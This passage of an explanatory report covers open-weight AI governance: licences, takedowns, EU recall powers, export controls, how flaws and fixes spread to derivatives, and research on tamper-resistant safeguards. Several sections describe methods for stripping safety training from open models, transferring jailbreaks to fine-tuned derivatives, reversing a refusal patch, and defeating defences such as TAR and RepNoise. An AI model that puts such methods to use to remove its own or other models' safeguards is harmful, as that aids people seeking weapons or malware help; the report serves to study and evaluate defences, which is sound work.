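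California has tried to give licences more force through its AI Transparency Act, which requires developers of generative AI systems to make those systems add hidden labels identifying content as AI-made. If a developer learns that a licensee has altered a system so that it can no longer add the labels, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The licensee's legal duty to stop therefore does not depend on copyright alone. But the developer has to find out about the change first, and a licensee working on a private machine has no reason to report it.

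Microsoft put its conditions on the use of VibeVoice in the model card, a description published with the weights, and not in the licence. According to Vladiussion's copy of the card, the release is not licensed for cloning voices without consent or for disinformation. The MIT licence has no such limits. It requires users to keep a copyright notice with the material and has no clause for ending permission later, so AEmotion Studio treats the licence on the removed weights as still in force. A developer that wants the option of ending a licence has to write it in before release.

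Licences influence companies that have a business to protect. In July 2025 Stability AI, which develops the Stable Diffusion models, changed its terms to ban sexually explicit content. Civitai, a site where people share image models and generate pictures, announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would stop offering Stability's core models in its generator, a day before the new terms took effect. This happened without a court's involvement and cut off the many people who used those models through Civitai's servers, but anyone who had downloaded the models could keep using them.

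**Platform takedowns.** A takedown notice can work even if the claim behind it is weak. US copyright law protects a site from liability for its users' uploads if it promptly removes material after a proper notice, so GitHub had good reason to act on Meta's letter without deciding whether anyone can own a set of weights. But platforms have some discretion. When Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove Runway's Stable Diffusion 1.5 as leaked intellectual property, the site marked the page as disputed and waited for a formal legal request. Stability AI then withdrew its complaint, according to the Hugging Face thread *Legal issue(s)*, and the model stayed on Runway's page until Runway took it down.

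Platforms can also remove models under their own rules, but other platforms may have different rules. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models built to recreate real people. Users moved some of them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media counted about 5,000, according to *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face also hosted a program that transfers models from Civitai in batches. Takedowns therefore work best when several large sites act together, but BitTorrent has no central operator to receive a notice.

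Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may "request" that the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which can do a wide range of tasks, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". Although this is worded as a request, Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring it. The law firm WSGR puts the maximum at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Act Service Desk says that the AI Office, the Commission department responsible, prefers to start with technical discussions and will turn to formal powers if those fail.

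The European Commission explains that the rules apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including one based elsewhere. Not everyone who has a copy is a provider. The Act's definition of recall also seems less demanding than the ordinary meaning. Article 3, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the recall of an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. Withdrawal is any measure aiming to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. These definitions cover AI systems, while Article 93 concerns models, so how they apply to models is open to argument. If the Commission reads them in the same way, a provider of open weights could meet the legal definition of a recall by taking down its own page, writing to the hosts it knows of and urging everyone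 else to delete the file, even if thousands of copies kept running.

Such a request could still matter a lot. A large company with European customers will not risk 3 per cent of its turnover, and the hosts it writes to may prefer to cooperate. A small developer outside Europe with no European income has much less to lose.

**US export controls.** American export law restricts what people send abroad or share with foreign nationals. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that explicitly covered model weights, but only those of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The department left out open-weight models because it judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish the weights "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong. The essay adds that US courts treat code as a form of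 speech, which would make a ban on publishing weights hard to defend. In May 2025 the department told its officials not to enforce the rule and began to rescind it.

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 took the model out of use because Anthropic could switch it off. The order's legal basis is contested. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the department has traditionally taken a "release" of technology to mean handing over something such as source code, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A download of weights looks much more like a release in this sense. But American export rules also largely exempt technology that is already public, so a developer that publishes its weights may put them outside the controls.

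China may end up in a similar position. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. The draft list that followed in October exempts technology already public through open-source releases, according to the news site AsiaOne.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) goes further, arguing that a domestic ban on models that fail a safety assessment would drive a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies would not want to use it. Critics argue that weights spread worldwide in minutes,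 so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that most people need a site such as Hugging Face to find a model and a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run it, and that US law can reach all of these. For hosts and users outside US jurisdiction, he proposes cooperation with China.

His argument is strongest for very large models, which few people can run on their own hardware. It is much weaker for VibeVoice-Large, which fits on a memory stick and has been compressed by AEmotion Studio to run in about 8 gigabytes of memory. MacCarthy compares his ban to existing laws against guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images. Child abuse images are the closest comparison, since they are also files that anyone can copy. But many countries make it a crime to possess them, which puts a duty on each person who has a copy, and none of the four tools above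 puts such a duty on people who have copies of model weights.

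## How flaws and fixes spread through copies and derivatives

### Why inheritance runs one way

A derivative starts as a copy of its parent's weights, so it can inherit the parent's flaws, but it does not receive repairs the developer later makes to the parent.

Let P stand for the parent's original weights and C for the changes that fine-tuning made to them, so the derivative's weights are P + C. If the developer repairs the parent by making a change R, the new parent is P + R, but the derivative is still P + C. There are three ways to repair the derivative. The first is to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired parent, which should give something close to P + R + C but requires the original training data. The second is to merge the derivative with the repaired parent, although a plain average of the two is P + ½(R + C), which keeps only half of each change. The third is to add R, or an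 approximation of it, directly to the derivative. All three methods have to be repeated for every derivative.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) make the same point about security in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*: a parent model's vulnerability spreads to its child, but not the reverse. They cite a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which jailbreaks developed on a base model worked better against its fine-tuned derivatives than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models did. An attacker could therefore develop a jailbreak on a public model and then try it on a company's private derivative.

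Fine-tuning a model can weaken an existing flaw or add a new one. A flaw in the parent model is therefore a good reason to test its derivatives, but it doesn't prove that they share it.

An ordinary program usually refers to the libraries it needs by name, so its developer can get a repaired library by rebuilding the program. A derivative model contains its parent's weights instead of a reference to them, so its developer can't bring in a repaired parent this way. Adapters, which are small files of changes that a program adds to the base model when loading it, are a partial exception. Users could load an adapter on top of the repaired base, but someone would have to check that it still works, because its maker trained it on the old one.

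### Flagged models in other people's software

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced where 16,977 unsafe models from Hugging Face had ended up. The list came from a January 2026 snapshot of a database run by the security company Protect AI, which also supplies the safety warnings that Hugging Face displays.

| Where the flagged models turned up | Number of flagged models | Extent |
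|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned derivatives on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Web applications hosted by Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

These counts measure exposure, and nobody has shown that attackers exploited the models in these projects. A program that mentions a model may never load it. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 mentions, is a dummy that Hugging Face made for automated testing. But the search also missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name while running.

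Some of the files contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens them, which is possible because an older file format called pickle can store executable code along with the weights. Other models perform unsafe operations while running. The database also covers backdoors, which are hidden changes to a model's structure that produce bad output when a certain trigger appears in the input. Nguyen and colleagues looked more closely at how programs used 289 of the models and found that 237 had the file problem, 59 had unsafe operations and none had a backdoor.

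A model that gives dangerous advice or invents facts would not appear on this list, so the study doesn't measure how many derivatives inherit harmful answers. An unsafe file is also much easier to repair than a model that gives harmful answers, because the maintainer can save the same weights in a safer format without changing the model's answers. Scanners can find unsafe files automatically, but someone checking a model's answers has to question it and may ask the wrong questions.

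The example that Nguyen and colleagues follow most closely is a small model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, with more than 655,000 downloads. Even the easy repair spread poorly there. Other people had fine-tuned the model into 24 derivatives, and only four of those had moved to the safer format. The makers of these derivatives may never have seen the warning. Most of the 24 had not been scanned either. Overall, the scanner had flagged 43 of the 419 derivatives, but this does not show that about a tenth of derivatives inherit the flaw, because nobody knows how many of the unscanned ones it would flag.

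Developers could often have protected themselves when loading a model. Nguyen and colleagues identified 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that made its flaw relevant. In 553 of them, the program used a loading function that lacked the necessary protection or left the protection off. The researchers had already narrowed their search to risky kinds of loading, so the rate for all programs would be lower. None of the recurring patterns in the code included a check on where the model came from or whether its file was intact.

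Ordinary software has tools that alert a project when one of its libraries has a known flaw, but Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for AI models. They suggest putting warnings into the functions that programs use to download models. Many programming frameworks rely on the same few functions from Hugging Face, so warnings there could reach many projects at once.

### Finding a model's descendants

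A developer has to find the makers of derivatives before it can warn them. People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name the model they started from, but the field is optional and nobody checks it. Nguyen and colleagues relied on this field to find 419 derivatives of the flagged models, so the real number is probably higher.

Ogawa and colleagues tried to recover models' family trees without relying on what uploaders report. Their main method, TRACE-Edge, uses the fact that training a model on a text raises the probability it assigns to that text, and that the model's derivatives keep some of this increase. Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on maths problems, and someone else then fine-tunes the maths model on translation. The translation model has improved at one task compared with the maths model and at two compared with the base, which suggests that the maths model is its direct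 parent and the base is its grandparent.

To turn this into a score, the method takes a model m and a possible parent f. For each task, it measures how much more probable m finds a set of example answers than f does, using the average difference in log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of one). The score is

s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|),

where δ₁ is the largest of these differences, δ₂ is the second largest and δ_min is the lowest. The score is high when m has gained on exactly one task and has hardly changed on the others. A grandparent scores lower because δ₂ is also large. If f is really m's child, then m does worse than f on the task f was trained on, and δ_min is clearly negative. After scoring every pair, the method picks the family tree with the highest total.

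The test used 25 small trees of seven or nine models each, built from Llama and Qwen base models. TRACE-Edge identified the right parent 74 per cent of the time when the investigator had the actual training examples, and 55.8 per cent of the time with new examples of the same kind. Calling every model a direct child of the base would have been right 32 per cent of the time. On trees built from the largest base model, TRACE-Edge was right only 23 per cent of the time with new examples, which is worse than that naive answer.

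The conditions were also favourable, because the investigator knew the base model and the full list of possible training tasks, had access to every model in the tree, and did not have to handle merged models. On a public site, intermediate models may be private or deleted, and merging is common.

Comparing weights works better when a derivative's weights are public. In the same trees, a simple comparison found every link between parent and child, although it didn't show which model came first. A platform that already stores the files might therefore be able to map many of a faulty model's close relatives. TRACE-Edge is more useful for derivatives that companies offer only through an API, but it works only if the API reports the model's probabilities.

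### Patching derivatives afterwards

Retraining every derivative would be expensive, and outsiders often don't know how each one was trained. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested whether one patch could repair a whole family of models. The patch is meant to strengthen a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken that tendency unintentionally.

They make the patch from the family's original instruction-tuned model, which its developer has trained to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. They give it a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and record its internal activity just before it answers. Subtracting the average for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones gives a direction, v, that roughly represents the model's recognition that it should refuse. The patch then changes selected tables of weights, W,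 by

ΔW = λv(vᵀW).

With v scaled to length one, this increases the part of the table's output along v by a fraction λ, which was 0.2 in the main tests on small models. Finding the direction took a minute or two on one graphics card. The user can then add the patch to any model in the same family without training that model, and can remove the patch later.

Han and Takahashi scored the models on refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, answering harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. Each cell in the table below gives the original model's score, then the average for other models in its family, then the average for those same models with the patch. Higher scores are better.

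| Family | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests | Average of all four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights (8 models) | 55.8 / 50.9 / 59.3 | 27.4 / 30.0 / 27.9 | 40.2 / 36.1 / 38.4 |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion weights (4 models) | 64.0 / 64.7 / 68.2 | 46.4 / 26.3 / 24.4 | 51.0 / 43.3 / 46.1 |
| Qwen, 27 billion weights (4 models) | 55.0 / 52.7 / 58.3 | 44.6 / 41.1 / 33.5 | 54.4 / 50.8 / 50.5 |

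The patch made all three families refuse more harmful requests than before, and more than the original models did, but it also made them refuse more harmless ones. It was still an overall improvement for the two small families. For the 27-billion-parameter family, the losses on harmless requests and general ability slightly outweighed the gains.

The averages also hide three Llama derivatives that got worse overall, by 1.1 to 2.0 points. Han and Takahashi turned a 1.8-point loss on one of them, Vikhr-Instruct, into a 0.5-point gain by making the patch with a different set of harmless prompts. A patch that suits most of a family can still need adjusting for particular members, so somebody has to test it on each one.

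Small differences in these scores mean little, because the three AI models that judged the answers all agreed in only 22.4 per cent of cases. Relying on one judge could turn an apparent improvement in safety into a decline. The tests also used fixed lists of prompts, whereas a real attacker would keep changing the prompt until something worked. The patch strengthens refusal in general, so it wouldn't help against a hidden backdoor or a habit of inventing facts. It could also help people remove safeguards, because applying it with the opposite sign weakens refusals.

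*SafeTune (2026)* is a software library that relies on developers to measure and repair safety losses after they fine-tune a model. This makes sense because they know what the derivative is for and can tell if a repair has damaged it. But many derivatives have no active maintainer, and it is still unknown whether the repairs survive further fine-tuning.

### Restrictions that disappear along the way

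Conditions of use are even easier to lose than safety training because they are in licences and descriptions rather than in the weights, and whoever uploads a derivative has to copy them across. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) checked how often this happens. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified more than a million links between parents and derivatives. They then traced the descendants of 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses.

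Evidence of the restrictions halved every 1.31 generations. On the fitted curve, about 59 per cent of direct derivatives still show a restriction, falling to about 35 per cent in the next generation and about 20 per cent in the one after that. Xu and colleagues also found that, by the seventh generation, only 9 per cent of models had a public record complete enough to determine whether any restriction applied.

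For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at Python software packages, starting from those with strict sharing conditions. On a scale where 1 is the strictest, average licence strictness fell to 0.53 one step away and 0.42 two steps away, then roughly levelled off. They attribute the difference to the explicit references between packages, which a computer can follow back to the source. The comparison is imperfect because sharing conditions differ from bans on harmful uses, but it suggests that openness alone is not the cause.

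A restriction that disappears from a model's page may still be legally binding, as far as such licences bind anyone. A derivative can also keep or lose its parent's safety training regardless of whether it keeps the licence text. These figures do show how poorly information passes from a model to its descendants. A safety warning would probably be passed on less often than a licence, because the developer usually issues it after people have made their derivatives and no longer have a reason to copy it across.

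Most popular models have no use restrictions to pass on. Chae, Kim and colleagues found an acceptable-use policy for only 106 (21.2 per cent) of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026). Restrictions also get lost when developers build applications. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), licences written specifically for AI models are kept in only 4.2 per cent of the steps from a model to an application.

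Platforms could make licence restrictions easier to trace by changing their rules. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, requiring derivatives to inherit their parents' licence terms made no difference to how far restrictions could be traced unless the platform enforced the rule in more than half of the cases with missing information. Many model families had no usable licence information to inherit. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked better. When the platform enforced this in three-quarters of cases, restrictions could be traced for about 20 generations on average, up from seven, though results varied widely between runs. A similar requirement to name the parent model would make it easier to send out warnings, but someone would still have to make the repair.

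### How updates do spread

When a host switches to a repaired version, its customers get it without doing anything. The developer can also put a repaired file at the old file's address. A program that requests a model by name normally gets whatever is there at the next download, so the repair may arrive without anyone noticing. But a program's developers can also tie it to one exact version, and Nguyen and colleagues mention that Hugging Face recommends doing so for security. This stops an attacker from substituting a malicious file, but it also blocks genuine repairs. In either case, a compressed copy made by a third party keeps the flaw until someone makes a new copy from the repaired file.

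Even official copies of a model can fall out of sync. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models (2025)* describes updates appearing on GitHub well before Hugging Face, or the other way round. One version of BERT, an early language model from Google, came out on GitHub in 2019 but reached Hugging Face only in 2022. Someone who checks only one site can wrongly believe they have the latest version.

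More often, people leave a faulty model because a better one comes out, and they may never have heard of the fault. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science (2026)* finds that researchers use each year's new models for a shorter time than the previous year's. This also holds for open-weight models, for which the time falls by roughly a quarter with each release year. If other users behave the same way, faulty models will fall out of use faster than they used to. But their successors may have the same faults, and researchers probably have more reason than most users to try new models.

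Old models stay in use for a long time. *When Technology Outruns Science (2026)* looked at 1,809 cases in which researchers published an evaluation of a language model with an identifiable successor. In 91.1 per cent of them, the successor was already available when the evaluation appeared, and for 2026 the figure was 97 per cent. These figures overstate how slowly people switch, because a study can take months to publish and its authors may have switched models in the meantime. Some researchers also had good reason to study the older model, and the release of a newer version does not necessarily mean that the old one was faulty.

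When a provider shuts down a closed model, its users have to stop using it. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress (2026)* examined 20,575 papers that used closed models from major providers. By June 2026, 34.3 per cent of them had used at least one model that the provider had since shut down. For 1,348 papers, all the closed models they used from these providers were gone, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service. With open weights, a researcher can still go back to a faulty version and study what was wrong with it.

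It would be more useful to know how many people still run a faulty version after a repair comes out. Hugging Face has some of the necessary records, including the weekly download counts back to June 2020 that *Economies of Open Intelligence (2025)* uses. But a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to a million people, so these counts don't measure how much a faulty version is still used.

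### How the uncorrected share falls over time

A simple formula shows how these different kinds of user affect the result. Suppose a repair comes out on day 0. A fraction u of the model's use never moves to the repaired version, and the rest moves over steadily, with half of what remains switching every h days. After t days, the uncorrected share is

u + (1 − u) · 2^(−t/h).

If u = 10 per cent and h = 90 days, a quarter of the willing users have still to switch after 180 days, or two half-lives. The uncorrected share is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25, or 32.5 per cent. It drops to 15.6 per cent after 360 days, then falls slowly towards a floor of 10 per cent. These values of u and h are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real model.

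Faster updating matters most at first. If better warnings cut the half-life to 45 days, the share after 180 days would be 15.6 per cent instead of 32.5. Halving the group that never updates, to 5 per cent, would only reduce the share to 28.8 per cent. After two years, faster updating would make almost no further difference, while halving that group would reduce the share from about 10 per cent to about 5.

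Derivatives tend to raise both numbers. Their users can't install a repair until someone makes one for that derivative, and the formula omits this delay. If the maker has lost interest, everyone who stays with that derivative belongs in u, even if they are willing to update. The formula also assumes that total use stays constant and that nobody new starts using the old version. If a model is losing users, the amount of faulty use could fall much faster than the faulty share.

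The formula is most misleading when some users want the fault. Suppose the fault is that the model helps people write malware, and 1 per cent of its use is by people who want that help. They will stay on the old version, so all their use is part of the 10 per cent that never updates. After two years, use of the faulty version has fallen by almost 90 per cent, but malicious use has not fallen, so its share of the faulty version's use has risen from 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. Malicious use could also grow, because people who had been using the repaired version, or had never used the model, can download an old copy once they learn what it will do.

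## Whether safeguards can be made to last before release

People who want a model's harmful behaviour will keep the old file, so the only safeguards sure to reach them are those already in the weights at release. Filters supplied alongside the model are no substitute. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can easily switch them off.

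With enough fine-tuning on enough data, someone can remove even the safeguards built into any model's weights, so a developer can only hope to make removal laborious. Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to remove a safeguard by altering the weights. Researchers often measure it in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after the model processes a small batch of examples.

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, train it to resist later changes, or keep it from learning dangerous material.

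### Refusal training

Most developers rely mainly on refusal training. After a model has learned from a vast amount of text, the developer trains it further to refuse harmful requests. This stops many people who simply ask, but it doesn't remove the model's underlying knowledge, so someone who reverses the training gets a fully capable model.

Safety training is cheap to undo. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 experiment in which ten training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API. The same attack worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Unlike Meta, OpenAI could respond by screening customers' training examples.

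Removing safeguards has also become easy. In May 2026 the Financial Times removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. Its report, which also appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), says the altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. In tests by the newspaper and the AI safety group Alice, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details. The creator of the software the newspaper used told it that, by his own count, people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had stripped the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

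Removing a model's refusals used to take time and deep expertise, but that changed dramatically within a few months, according to WYSU's public radio report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Safeguards are not much harder to remove from strong models than from weak ones. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) relays an analysis by Anthropic of GLM-5.3, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and puts the cost of removing its safeguards at about $1,200.

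Even models that nobody has tampered with do not reliably refuse harmful requests. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot study by Tech Against Terrorism, in which almost a third of AI models' responses gave meaningful help to someone preparing terrorist activity.

### Training a model to resist changes

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to build safeguards that would survive fine-tuning. In their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the developer first adds an ordinary safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous material. The developer then simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the weights from before the attack so that similar attacks will work less well. The developer repeats this cycle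 hundreds of times with different attacks.

In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L₁(θ′)] + λ₂ · L₂(θ),

where θ′ stands for the weights after a simulated attack and E for the average over many attacks. L₁ is low when the attacked model still fails at the dangerous subject, and L₂ is low when the model works normally on everything else before any attack. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. Without L₂, the developer could succeed by filling the model with noise, which would resist tampering perfectly and be useless.

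Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They measured its dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert topics that are close to weapons work but not themselves hazardous. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. They then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, each 500 steps long by default.

| Subject | Dangerous knowledge without TAR | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge without and with TAR |
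|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% / 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% / 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% / 60.7% |

Other methods did much worse. In biosecurity, the best of them let the model recover to 61.3 per cent on average. However, TAR lowered general knowledge by an average of 10.6 points, a serious drawback for a developer whose model has to compete. It was also far less effective at protecting refusals than at hiding knowledge. After tampering, 63.9 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5 per cent against a model with ordinary refusal training.

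### Why claims of durability mislead

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested TAR and a similar method, RepNoise, using only the kinds of attack that each method's inventors had said it could withstand. For TAR, they ran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random numbers used in training. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely. In the new runs, each of the three attacks, at its most successful, raised the model's score on the biosecurity questions above 60 per cent, close to the undefended model's score. Shuffling the attacker's training examples was enough to make RepNoise fail in some settings.

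The original results fell within the range that the repeated runs produced, so they were not wrong. But an attacker can try several times and keep the best result, so one failed attempt is poor evidence that a safeguard works. Averages can mislead for the same reason. If 25 attacks leave a model at 25 per cent and one restores it to 70 per cent, the average is 26.7 per cent. That looks like an almost perfect defence, but the attacker has a model that scores 70 per cent.

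Qi and colleagues also doubted that the dangerous knowledge had been removed. They fine-tuned the TAR model on biology text that it was supposed to retain, with none of the material that TAR was meant to remove, and its score on the dangerous questions largely recovered. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its harmful behaviour. This training could not have taught the models the missing material, so they must still have had it. TAR's protection seemed to depend on the attacker's training becoming unstable in its first few steps, which Qi and colleagues could avoid with minor changes to the settings.

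Qi and colleagues quote Tamirisa and colleagues as claiming resistance to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. In a later version of the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" and thank Qi and several of Qi's co-authors for discussions. Qi and colleagues recommend narrow claims like this and compare them with the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating, for example, certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

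Researchers have since developed more demanding tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each pairing of model and tampering method. It kept the most harmful result from each pairing, counting only those in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability. Without that condition, a model that agreed to everything but was too damaged to do anything useful would look dangerous.

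Harmfulness was scored from 0 to 1, based on how willing, specific and convincing the answers were. In the worst case, all 21 models scored above 0.74, including five with special defences such as TAR. The models had at most 8 billion weights, so the results do not directly describe the largest open-weight models, but they give no reason to expect any present defence of this kind to last.

Researchers have so far made more progress in finding flaws in safeguards than in making them strong. Hossain and colleagues also cite a finding by Casper and colleagues that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while other teams that test the defences find several hundred at best. Counting steps is an imperfect measure too, because a safeguard may weaken long before it fails. *TamperTest* therefore tracks a model throughout fine-tuning instead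 of checking it only at the start and end. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* adds that people running a model themselves may be able to bypass its safeguards without altering its weights, by interfering with its prompts or internal activity while it runs.

### Leaving dangerous material out

If a model never learns something, an attacker can't uncover that knowledge and has to teach it to the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models received all the text, while for others the researchers first removed documents that might teach knowledge related to biological weapons.

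The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a list of suspicious words and passes any document with fewer than two of them. This clears more than 90 per cent of documents. A small AI model then sorts the rest into documents to keep and documents to remove. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter version that skips the second stage and removes everything the word list catches, including a lot of harmless biology. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model.

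The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on one version of the WMDP biology questions, designed to prevent guessing from the wording of the options. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked them with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with defences added after the main training. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid the added defences but did not bring back the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

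In absolute terms, this is still not much protection. One such attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the cost at about $200 and notes that nobody has rigorously studied how tamper resistance changes with model size. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to struggle most with finding good training text. Creating the WMDP questions and the accompanying text cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble. But if someone posts such material online, later attackers won't have to pay to assemble it.

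The best-known weakness of filtering is that a user can supply the missing knowledge along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given a summary containing the answer. A model connected to a search engine could find such summaries itself. Adding circuit breaking, a second defence that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text, prevented the models from using the summaries. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

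This weakness matters less when the text already contains everything an attacker needs, since the attacker could read it without a model, and more if the model can combine scattered findings or explain them to a beginner. The experiment didn't test whether a model could do either. It used multiple-choice questions and small models that could not compete with other open models of their size. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that better attacks than theirs probably exist.

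Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. Models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, but not a general tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Kawin Ethayarajh, an AI researcher at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removing dangerous material could leave a model too "naive" to notice malicious use. Hacking is a particularly difficult case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

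The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* nevertheless ranks careful selection of training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. The other is an audit by testers who can alter the model. Institute staff took part in the O'Brien study, so the paper's support for data selection is not an independent endorsement.

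Filtering is also hard to correct. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed something, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

### Testing the worst case before release

Since no safeguard reliably lasts, a developer can test how much harm its model could do without any. In this worst-case test, the developer fine-tunes its own model for harm, as an attacker would, before deciding whether to publish the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two downloadable models.

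They imagined a skilled attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but could spend at least a million dollars on computing to train one further. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its abilities. They then trained it in biology, using specialist data and giving it a web browser, and in hacking, using practice challenges.

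OpenAI wanted to know whether this would bring the model to "High" capability, its threshold for serious danger. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues therefore compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High.

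In biology, the extra training helped considerably, partly because the model no longer refused. On one set of written questions, its score rose from zero to above an expert baseline of about 20 per cent. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near this model's level before the extra training.

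The hacking results were more reassuring. Training slightly improved scores on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error, and o3 still scored higher. None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field, and the company released the model.

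Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what those models could do and probably overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. This made the test stricter, but other weaknesses could have hidden a danger. Their training sets were fairly small, the hacking set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and they did not try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

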